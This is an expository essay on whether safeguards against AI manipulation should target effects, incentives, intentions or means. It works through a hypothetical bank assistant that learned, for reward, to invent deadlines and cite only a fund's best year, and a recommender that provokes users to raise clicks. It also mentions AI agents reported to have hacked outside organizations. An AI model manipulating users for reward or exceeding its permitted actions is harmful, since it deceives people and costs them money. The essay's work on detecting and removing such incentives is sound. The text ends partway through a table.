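# Whether anti-manipulation safeguards for AI should target effects, incentives or intentions

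## Influence, manipulation and what a safeguard can target

Chatbots, recommender systems and other AI systems change what people believe, want and buy. Much of this influence is harmless or useful, but some of it bypasses a person's reasoning, which is usually called manipulation. People sometimes use AI to manipulate others on purpose, as in fraud or propaganda, but a system can also behave manipulatively when nobody planned it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. The system may imitate manipulative text in its training data, or training may reinforce manipulative behavior because it brings in more approval, clicks or viewing time. Lawmakers, developers and testers who want to prevent unplanned manipulation have to decide what to look for.

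Suppose a bank gives its customers a chat assistant that compares products in online shops and suggests where to put savings. The developer trained it on the rating a customer gives after each conversation and on whether the conversation ends in a purchase or a deposit. A year later, the bank's analysts notice that customers who use the assistant spend more than similar customers who don't. They buy the more expensive washing machine with the extended warranty, and they hold savings funds with high annual fees. Nobody told the assistant to push costly products, but in its logs, it often tells customers that an offer is about to end, or quotes a fund's best year and leaves out the others.

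The bank could respond in four ways. It could track what customers spend and step in when they end up worse off. It could stop rewarding completed purchases. It could try to find out whether the assistant chooses its remarks because they lead to sales. Or it could forbid remarks about expiring offers unless the offer really is expiring, regardless of what caused the remarks or how they affect sales. A safeguard's target is what it looks for and acts on. The targets of these four responses are effects, incentives, aims and means, respectively. The facts so far do not settle which response is right, or even whether anything is wrong. The more expensive washing machine may last twice as long, and people who take shopping advice from a chatbot may always have spent more freely.

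### Kinds of influence

Influence is any change in a person's beliefs, preferences, feelings or behavior that a system's output causes. The term does not imply blame. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), the philosopher Klenk borrows the example of a passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle in the road. The warning influences the driver, but nobody would object to it.

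Rational persuasion is influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can inspect and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The bank's assistant would persuade rationally if it set out the price, energy use and repair record of two washing machines and explained why it preferred one.

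Manipulation bypasses or subverts that scrutiny. It may exploit a bias or misrepresent information, but it does not require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes. Quoting only a fund's best year works the same way. Both groups of researchers treat deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

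Coercion worsens a person's options without impairing their reasoning. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein defines it as the threat or use of force, extends the term to cases such as an employer threatening dismissal, and notes that it is usually blunt and open. If the assistant threatened to freeze an account until the customer bought the warranty, the customer would fully understand the situation.

Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them, as when a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level or a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out. Some nudges only supply information. Others rely on inertia or framing. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert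 Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) records no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. This matters for the bank because its assistant has to list products in some order, and any order will favor some of them.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can harm a person in two ways, which Akbulut and colleagues measure separately. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning. Outcome harm is the damage done by the resulting belief or choice. If an assistant invents a deadline and the customer ignores it, there is process harm but no outcome harm. An invented deadline might even benefit a customer by hurrying them into a pension plan they badly needed. Honest advice to buy a fund that later collapses leads to a bad outcome without manipulation.

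A law can target manipulative behavior itself or the harm that results from it. Akbulut and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by outcome, because Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They think this definition is too narrow for testing a model before release, for two reasons. First, a tester can reliably observe a model's behavior before release, while real damage comes later. Second, manipulative behavior might predict damage, so counting it could give an easy early warning. Their results weaken the second reason, since the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far participants changed their beliefs or behavior.

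### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers disagree about whether the bank's assistant could be manipulating anyone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Noggle's theory, as Klenk summarizes it in Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), is that manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. If either view is right, the analysts have found manipulation only if someone at the bank, or the assistant itself, had the relevant intention.

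There are good reasons to insist that manipulation requires intention. Many things sway people without their noticing, and most of them are not manipulation. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, who want to do without intention, give an example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) that poses a problem for their own view. Daniel, three months sober, goes to dinner and sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. He suddenly wants to get drunk again. The stranger's appearance has bypassed Daniel's reasoning, but the stranger has not manipulated him. Intention also seems to change the moral character of otherwise identical acts. Noggle points out that people bump into each other all the time in a crowded subway car, but this does not excuse a passenger who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

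But software can produce a trick that nobody thought of. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and sees which does better. Klenk describes tests that run automatically and install the winning version. A designer who only wants a "good" page can end up with one that exploits its visitors, and many people would call that page manipulative.

Marcia Baron takes a position between the two. She argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about the means. Manipulators need not be aware that they are manipulating. In Kate Manne's example, Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and the presents make them feel guilty, though she never consciously meant them to. On Baron's account, the bank seems to be a manipulator, because it wanted sales and did not check how the assistant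 was getting them.

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) drops the requirement that manipulation be intentional. It defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal through means that are not chosen in order to show the person reasons. "Aimed" here refers to function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designers intended. Pepp and her co-authors keep the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning and add a causal condition. On their account, a behavior is manipulative if it tends to influence people in this way and that tendency partly explains why the behavior exists. The stranger is not manipulative on this account, since the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face. The assistant's remarks about expiring offers are manipulative if training reinforced them because hurried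 customers buy.

These two accounts treat true and relevant information differently. Klenk counts it as manipulation when a politician gives voters good arguments purely because good arguments win elections. By the same logic, an assistant that cites accurate repair records only because they sell washing machines would be manipulating its customers. Pepp and her co-authors would not call this manipulation, since the customers still decide by their own reasoning. Klenk admits that the indifference criterion may be too broad and count generative AI systems as manipulative when they do nothing objectionable.

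Accounts of manipulation that do not require intention have a clear advantage for someone investigating the bank, who does not have to establish intent. The investigation is still difficult because the investigator must explain why a behavior is there, which for a trained model requires evidence about its training.

### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues do not pick a winner among the definitions. They sort the ingredients that definitions use into four axes.

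| Axis | What it refers to | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Influencing people in some way raises the system's reward in training | Completed purchases raise the assistant's score |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how a behavior serves an objective | The assistant mentions a deadline because it expects a sale to follow |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Customers take a sales tactic for neutral information |
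| Harm | The person is worse off than they would have been without the influence | Customers pay for warranties they would otherwise have declined |

None of the four works as a definition by itself. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but too little data or training to learn that manipulation would be rewarded. Even an untrained system with random settings, which has no incentive to manipulate, could, with tiny probability, do something highly manipulative. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

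A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent also covers accidents, such as a harmful message that a system happens to try once while exploring at random. But including intent means someone has to measure it, and researchers have not agreed how. Carroll and colleagues stress that when they use the word "intent", they are not making claims about a system's mind or moral status, or taking responsibility away from its designers.

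Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt the view that manipulation must be covert. People call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though these are usually obvious to their target. Covertness is also difficult to establish by asking users, because they may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it changed their behavior can itself prompt them to say yes.

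Harm is the element of manipulation that matters most to the public and depends most on value judgments. To say that a person is worse off, one has to say what would have happened otherwise and which changes count as losses. This may be manageable for a system that recommends washing machines, but it is much harder when a news recommender shifts its users' politics.

Three of the axes correspond to targets for a safeguard. Harm corresponds to effects, intent corresponds to aims, and incentives are both an axis and a target. Covertness is narrower than the fourth target, means, because a rule about means can forbid a false deadline even when every customer knows it is false.

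### Acting without an agreed definition

Researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some philosophers doubt that the dispute can be resolved. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have each argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions covers everything people call manipulation.

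A safeguard can go ahead without an agreed definition of manipulation, because it needs only a target that people can recognize, and that target need not match the concept exactly. The bank can ban invented deadlines without first deciding whether they are manipulation or plain lying. Anne Barnhill recommends a similar approach for applied ethics, which is to identify the specific feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that government should regulate. Carroll and colleagues think precautions are probably warranted because, without a definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems are learning to manipulate people.

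Researchers already measure manipulation without having to show that the model was deliberate. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but they count manipulative tactics in a model's messages and changes in what participants believe and do.

Klenk objects to doing without a unified concept of manipulation. The requirements of a safeguard built on a list of suspicious features can conflict, for instance when transparency about an influence gets in the way of preventing harm. And if a law punishes people for manipulation, they are entitled to know what the forbidden acts have in common. The objection has some force against a ban on "manipulation" as such, but much less against a ban on invented deadlines, which anyone can understand. The philosophical dispute still matters when someone has to choose between targets, because a rule that requires intent will miss the automated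 A/B test, and a rule modeled on Klenk's view will cover the politician with the good arguments.

### Three jobs and three tests

The choice also depends on whether the task is writing rules, shaping training or assessing a finished model. Rules can appear in a statute or in a model specification, the document in which a developer publishes how its models should behave. Companies need to know from the rules in advance what to avoid, and a regulator has to be able to show afterwards that a company broke them. To shape training, the developer needs something to adjust or penalize across a vast number of conversations before any customer has lost money. Akbulut and colleagues assessed a finished model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

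A target can suit one of these jobs but not another. The bank's developer can look up what the training rewarded and change it in an afternoon, but an outside tester who can only chat with the assistant can't look it up. Carroll and colleagues describe this difficulty with recommender systems, whose owners rarely give researchers access and have little to gain from a public finding of manipulation.

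For each job, three tests help to compare the targets. The first is whether anyone can measure the target with the evidence the job provides. Sales figures are easy to collect, but it is hard to estimate how many sales would have happened without the assistant.

The second is whether the target still works when systems become more capable. A list of forbidden tactics covers only the tactics its writers know about, and Carroll and colleagues warn that opaque models may use strategies their designers do not understand. They also point out that a system which plans over many steps has more opportunity to manipulate. No single recommendation can make a person addicted, but a long series might, and a check on individual messages would miss that effect.

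The third test is what the target misclassifies. A safeguard can flag benign influence as manipulation (a false positive) or miss manipulation (a false negative). Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of a program that puts math exercises in the order from which students learn most. The program is meant to change what students believe, and students may well have asked for it. A safeguard that acted only on proof of intent would instead produce false negatives, and could pass the bank's assistant while the bank's customers kept paying too much.

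## The case for targeting effects on people

The case for targeting effects is that people are harmed by what happens to them. The bank's customers have a grievance because they hold false beliefs about washing machines, made purchases they would otherwise have declined, or have less money for retirement. Incentives and intentions matter only because they can cause such harm, and either can exist without it.

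Looking at effects also makes investigation easier. The bank's analysts could see the extra spending in ordinary account records, without needing a theory of whether software can intend anything or a list of tricks to look for. If the assistant stopped inventing deadlines and sold the same warranties in some new way, the extra spending would still show up, even if it accumulated slowly.

Holding a developer responsible for its system's effects gives it a reason to examine the system closely. If it is responsible only for what it intended, it has a reason not to look, because ignorance can serve as an excuse. Courts do not always follow this reasoning, even where the law allows it. Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, observes that most American law on deceptive trading does not require intent, yet courts still treat proof of intent as key evidence.

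A safeguard that targets effects needs a definition of a bad effect. It could mean that a person ends up with less accurate beliefs, makes worse decisions or is worse off, and the same conversation can be bad by one of these measures but not by another.

### Belief accuracy

Suppose a customer is wondering whether to buy an extended warranty, and what matters is the chance that her washing machine will need a major repair within five years. Call the true chance p and her estimate q. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, charges her (1 − q)² if the machine breaks down and q² if it doesn't. Since it breaks down with probability p, her expected loss is

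p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability. The assistant can affect only (q − p)², the squared difference between her estimate and the true probability.

Suppose p is 0.2 and the customer's initial estimate is 0.4. Her expected loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The assistant then keeps telling her stories about flooded kitchens until her estimate reaches 0.7, and the loss rises to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The score is the same whether or not the stories were true.

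A tester can use this measure without knowing p, because the term p(1 − p) is the same before and after the conversation and cancels in the comparison. The tester records many customers' estimates before and after they talk to the assistant, waits to see which machines break down, and compares the average squared errors.

The method works only for questions whose answers eventually become known. Washing machine breakdown rates meet this condition, but the long-run return on a savings fund takes decades to learn, and many political questions never get an agreed answer. Someone also has to choose which beliefs to score. The choice matters because an assistant could leave customers with accurate estimates of breakdown rates but unaware of the fees they pay.

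### Decision quality

A false belief costs the customer money only if it changes what she does. Decision quality can therefore be measured by the value of the option she would choose if fully informed minus the value of the option she chooses, both judged by her own preferences.

Say the warranty costs €100 and covers a repair that would cost €200, and the customer cares only about expected cost. At the true probability of 0.2, the warranty is worth 0.2 × €200 = €40 to her, so she would decline it if she knew the odds. At her original estimate of 0.4, she values it at €80 and still declines. At 0.7, she values it at €140 and buys it, losing €60 in expected value.

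If the warranty cost €150, she would lose nothing from the same conversation, because even at 0.7 she would decline. If it cost €30, she would be right to buy it whatever the assistant told her. Her Brier loss is 0.41 in all three cases. A test based on accuracy would therefore flag the assistant even when it doesn't change her decision. A test based on decisions would pass it in those cases, even though it leaves her with a badly wrong belief that may hurt her the next time she buys something.

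"Fully informed" is the hard part to define. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) divides an informed decision into four parts: comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. Including the absence of manipulation is awkward because the measure is supposed to help detect manipulation.

Judging the purchase by her own preferences is no easier. A cautious person may sensibly pay more than €40 for peace of mind. But if the assistant made her cautious, the bank has to decide whether to use her old preferences or her new ones. Franklin and colleagues point out that systems that learn people's preferences also change them, and that a preference distorted today may affect behavior only much later.

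### Welfare and counterfactual harm

Welfare covers everything that matters to a person, including health and money. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn a common philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, an action harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. They compare the actual outcome with the outcome of some default action and count only the shortfall:

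harm = expected value of max{0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)},

where U is the person's own utility. Gains go into a separate total called benefit. Benefit minus harm equals the average change in utility.

Their main example shows why it helps to keep the two totals separate. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it. An assistant that steers most customers into better accounts and a few into ruinous funds resembles Treatment 2, and an average over all customers would hide the harm to those few.

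The formula also separates losses that an assistant causes from losses that would have happened anyway. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximizes expected return picks the factor of 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade, and may shrink or cancel her investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. One that penalizes counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return.

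Harm defined this precisely is hard to measure, because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. A randomized trial gives only averages, which are not enough to determine harm. In the medical example, survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2. Narrowing that range requires a causal model of how the treatment works.

Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the system's training objective. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective computed from outcomes alone will favor needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the system is retrained there. A developer who rewards only good customer outcomes could therefore still end up with a system that harms customers needlessly. The theorem shows only that such environments exist, not that they are common.

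### Choosing the baseline

Harm depends on the default, which the formula does not supply. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when judging a drug and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a rival definition that adds a default level of utility for comparison. For the bank, that level might be how well customers are entitled to do when they take its advice.

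Suppose a customer wants a €400 washing machine. If she had browsed on her own, she would have bought one for €500. After talking to an AI assistant, she buys one for €700, and a year later she says she is glad she did.

If her initial state is the baseline, the assistant is associated with €300 of extra spending. This baseline is easy to record, but using it means treating every significant change as suspect. Carroll and colleagues object that people change without being manipulated and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. Choosing this baseline tacitly assumes that a person's present state should be protected from change.

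A second baseline is her "natural shift", meaning how she would have changed without the system. By this standard the assistant added €200. This baseline requires a value judgment about what "without the system" means. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues list random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's product and no platform at all. The bank could compare its assistant with a price-comparison site or with a salesperson on commission, and the assistant would seem beneficial if the salesperson were pushy enough. Natural shifts may also be bad in themselves, since people can become more polarized without a recommender.

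If later endorsement is the baseline, the assistant did no harm, because the customer is glad. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people in advance how they want to be influenced and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. This is attractive because the standard comes from the person affected, but the influence may have produced the approval. If the assistant convinced her that cheap machines flood kitchens, she will be grateful to it. Someone has to decide whether to rely on her earlier or her later judgment, and Carroll and colleagues add that it may be unethical to respect some of people's wishes about their own future.

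The natural-shift baseline seems the most workable of the three for the bank, which could give a random group of customers a plain list of prices and repair records instead of the assistant. Choosing this comparison is still a value judgment, but outsiders can see and dispute it.

### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act wrote an effects test into law. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, in the draft of February 2025, break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

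1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

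The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behavior and from there to the harm. It is not a pure effects rule, because the second condition concerns means. It does not cover honest advice to buy a fund that later collapses, however large the loss.

The Commission reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively aim" to do so. Although the word seems to require intent, on this reading neither the company nor the system has to intend harm. This is close to Klenk's functional sense of "aimed".

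According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behavior. Legislators later added the words "or the effect", extending the ban to systems that change behavior unintentionally. The ban also applies where changing behavior is the "objective", which in the Commission's view can belong to the provider, the company deploying the system, or the system itself.

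To make an informed decision, a person has to know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behavior. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to sway an average consumer. Willis argues that such tests fail when software tailors each message to one person at one moment. The Commission says authorities may then look at the particular individuals affected.

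Significant harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity, duration and reversibility matter, as do the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be material, which probably excludes the bank's warranties. If a million customers each lose €60, the total is €60 million, but none of them has suffered significant harm. The losses from decades in a fund with high fees might qualify. Consumer law covers small losses, and *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, confirms that consumer law's rules on unfair commercial practices apply whether or not a company uses AI.

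### When no human intended it

The European Commission states explicitly that intent to distort behavior is sufficient for the ban to apply, but not necessary. The ban covers both routes to unplanned manipulation that Carroll and colleagues describe, imitation and reinforcement, and the Commission cites their paper on imitation.

It gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise hard without rest or water. The ban applies, even though the provider did not intend any harm, if one can reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer, say, a heart attack, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

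Ignorance is still an excuse in some circumstances. The Commission does not count a system's "merely incidental" manipulative behavior as purposefully manipulative if the company took suitable measures to prevent any significant harm that was likely. Harm from outside factors that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count either. This is close to a negligence standard. A developer that never tested its chatbot would be in a weak position, while one that followed good industry practice and missed something might be excused. How much this protects the public depends on how good that practice is, and methods for detecting manipulation are still immature.

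The European Commission approved the draft guidelines on February 4, 2025, and a final version followed in July. The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the law but do not bind anyone, including courts. The EU's Court of Justice has the authority to interpret the law.

There has been little enforcement to learn from. The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from August 2, 2026, according to the Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities setting a fine must weigh whether the breach was intentional or negligent, so intent still affects the penalty. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns AI agents that hacked outside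 organizations, not manipulation.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on September 17, 2026, also targets effects. It would require chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. Anyone who wants to use effects to approve a system before release faces the same difficulty.

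### Better beliefs by bad means

The main objection to an effects target is that a trick can have good effects. The customer in the earlier example puts the chance of a breakdown at 0.4 when it is really 0.2. She is hesitating over the machine, so the assistant invents a deadline. In her hurry she stops worrying, and her estimate falls to 0.2. Her expected Brier loss drops from 0.20 to 0.16, the lowest possible value. If she then buys the machine and it suits her, the decision and welfare measures improve too. Yet the assistant lied to her and gave her no reason to change her mind.

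Defenders of targeting effects can reply that a safeguard should judge the assistant's general behavior, not one lucky conversation. Suppose the next customer already has the right estimate, 0.2, and the same false deadline pushes it to 0. That customer's expected loss rises from 0.16 to 0.20, which cancels the first customer's gain. A push that moves every estimate by d, whatever the evidence, changes the expected loss by d² + 2d(q − p), where q is the customer's original estimate and p is the true probability. If customers' errors average out to zero, the average loss rises by d². The push reduces the average loss only if customers' average error is in the opposite direction and more than half the size of the push.

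This works against crude tricks that affect everyone alike. It fails against a system that can tell how far each customer is from the truth and hurry each one by the right amount, which would make all their estimates accurate without any of them knowing why.

For that case the effects camp needs another measure, one that treats damage to a person's reasoning or autonomy as an effect in its own right. A tester can look for this damage without taking a view about the AI's mind. After the conversation, the tester can ask the customer to explain her estimate, show her the machine's repair record to see whether she responds to it, and check how well she judges the next purchase alone. A customer who was rushed to the right number will often do badly on these tests. The tester can also ask about comprehension and an understanding of the AI's influence, two of the four parts of an informed decision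 that Franklin and colleagues list.

The AI Act's condition about informed decisions is a version of this measure, but the further condition of significant harm limits its use. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, lists systems that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices as unlikely to cause such harm. By the same logic, a false deadline that leads to a good purchase would not be banned.

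Measuring reasoning makes an effects target more credible but harder to apply. Such tests take longer than reading sales figures, and someone has to decide how to weigh accuracy against autonomy. They can also miss manipulation whose effects are brief. If the false deadline flustered the customer for ten minutes and the customer reasons as well as ever the next morning, a later test will find nothing wrong. Supporters of an effects target can then either accept that the deadline did no harm or condemn it because it was false, which is a rule about means.

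## The case for removing incentives to influence people

Measuring effects means waiting until an AI system has affected someone. The bank's analysts noticed the extra spending only after a year, and even a careful trial would have needed customers to talk to the assistant. But the developer could have inspected the assistant's reward before the first conversation, seen that a completed purchase raised the score, and asked what besides good advice might lead to purchases.

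Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so an assistant that can't raise its reward by changing customers' minds has no incentive to learn how. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that designers who manage incentives can discourage broad classes of strategies without knowing what form they would take.

Targeting incentives also avoids questions about machine minds. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) draws a comparison with economists, who design incentives for people without understanding how the brain produces each choice. Someone is also answerable for the incentive, because a designer's decisions can give an AI system an incentive to manipulate, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues. Bans on commissions for financial advisers apply the same idea to human sellers.

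Finally, removing the incentive to influence people means the designer doesn't have to decide which opinions people should hold. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses how hard it would be to specify which user preferences are desirable, and proposes instead to ensure that the system has no systematic incentive to change preferences.

### Causal influence diagrams

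An AI system's reward can depend indirectly on people's minds, so reading the reward is not enough to identify incentives to influence them. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks may have an incentive to change users' political opinions, even though those opinions are not part of its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding such incentives.

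The method starts with a causal influence diagram, a graph of how a system's choices lead to its reward. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for what it is trained to maximize, and structure nodes for everything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what information is available for that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

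Let D be the decision, X some other variable and U the total utility. Roughly, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X if it could gain or lose utility through X alone. To check this, take an optimal policy and keep everything as it is, except that X takes the value it would have had under some decision d. Call that value X_d and the resulting utility U(X_d). There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy,

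E[U(X_d) | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes].

The incentive is "instrumental" because X is a means to utility. If a decision changes X but no utility depends on X, the change is a side effect and there is no instrumental incentive.

Everitt and colleagues prove that one can rule out an incentive without calculating these expectations. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means the incentive exists for at least one way of filling in the numbers behind the arrows.

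If no path leads from D to X, the decision can't change X, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to U, changing X makes no difference to utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues show how to build, for any diagram with a path from D through X to U, a model in which the incentive is real. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive in every model of the diagram, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

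A content recommender chooses which posts to show a user in order to get clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The recommender may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, for instance because it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. It has no incentive to control the opinions the user started with, because the posts cannot affect them.

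Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The recommender still has a reason to choose posts that the user would like. The method works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have changed, the reward again depends on the posts' influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

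The same analysis shows that the bank's plan to stop rewarding purchases is incomplete. The plan removes the path from the assistant's remarks, through the customer's beliefs and purchases, to the reward. But the assistant also earns reward from the customer's rating, which depends on what the customer believes about the advice. It would therefore still have an incentive to make customers feel well advised, even though it would no longer have one to sell warranties.

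A causal influence diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, which is a serious limitation because any system trained on human ratings will have a path through human beliefs. Using the diagram also requires knowing the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues reply that this structure often follows from how designers build the system and its objective, but that is less true of the part inside the user's head. Carroll and colleagues (2023) doubt that anyone can cleanly separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, which the diagram would treat as different nodes. The theorem also covers only one decision, while a conversation involves many. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), existing formal work on incentives had not gone beyond a single agent making a single decision. Researchers can get around this by assuming in advance how the system will make its later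 decisions.

### Path-specific objectives

Rewarding a system for predicted clicks is one way to cut the causal path by which influencing people would increase its reward. Farquhar and colleagues developed a general method, called a path-specific objective, that covers this and several earlier proposals.

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs may qualify because it could be unethical to rank them. The price of an asset may qualify because deliberately moving it could be illegal. The method has four steps:

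1. The designer divides the world into the delicate state, Z, and the rest, S. For a recommender, Z might be users' preferences, while S includes how often they come back.
2. The designer chooses a default action and estimates how Z would develop if the system took it. The result is the "natural distribution" of Z. The most principled way to estimate it is to simulate a trustworthy default policy. Where that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how preferences usually drift, or freeze Z at its present value.
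3. For each action the system might take, the designer calculates the reward that would follow if S responded to the action but Z kept to its natural course.
4. Training maximizes this calculated reward.

If a is the action and ā the default, ordinary training maximizes the expected value of U(S_a, Z_a). Path-specific training instead maximizes the expected value of U(S_a, Z_ā), where S_a now means what follows from the action while Z takes its natural course. The estimate of Z must not depend on a, even indirectly, so the designer has to cut the arrows into Z from both the action and S. No path then leads from the action to Z, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that the system has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

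This makes the system indifferent to Z but doesn't make it protect Z. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary optimizer would push the person in and take the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot evaluates the short route as though the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route.

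Krueger and colleagues think indifference to whether people's preferences change is often better than an incentive to preserve those preferences, because good arguments and evidence also change them. If the bank rewarded its assistant for keeping customers' views fixed, the assistant would have an incentive to hide repair records that might change their minds.

The third step is difficult in practice because it requires the reward from a user who has seen the posts but has not changed as a result, and nobody can observe such a user. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects. Designers can calculate them in a simulation, but the safeguard then depends on how accurately the simulation models the user.

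### A recommender that looks two steps ahead

Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts, one after the other. If the first post is honest, it earns a reward of 6 and leaves the user unchanged, so the second post also earns 6, for a total of 12. If the first post is provocative, it earns only 5, but it makes the user angrier and more eager to click, so the second post earns 9, for a total of 14. A recommender that maximizes total reward therefore chooses the provocative post.

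Suppose we now treat the user's state of mind as delicate and hold it at its natural value. The provoking post still earns 5 now, but the next post earns the 6 that it would earn from an unchanged user. The total is 11, which is less than the honest post's 12.

The table adds three other posts. The total in the last column is the one that a path-specific objective maximizes.

| Post | Reward now | Reward next time | Two-step total | Total with the user's state held |
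|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Provoking | 5 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| More provoking | 7 | 9 | 16 | 13 |
| Newsletter invitation | 5 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Clickbait | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

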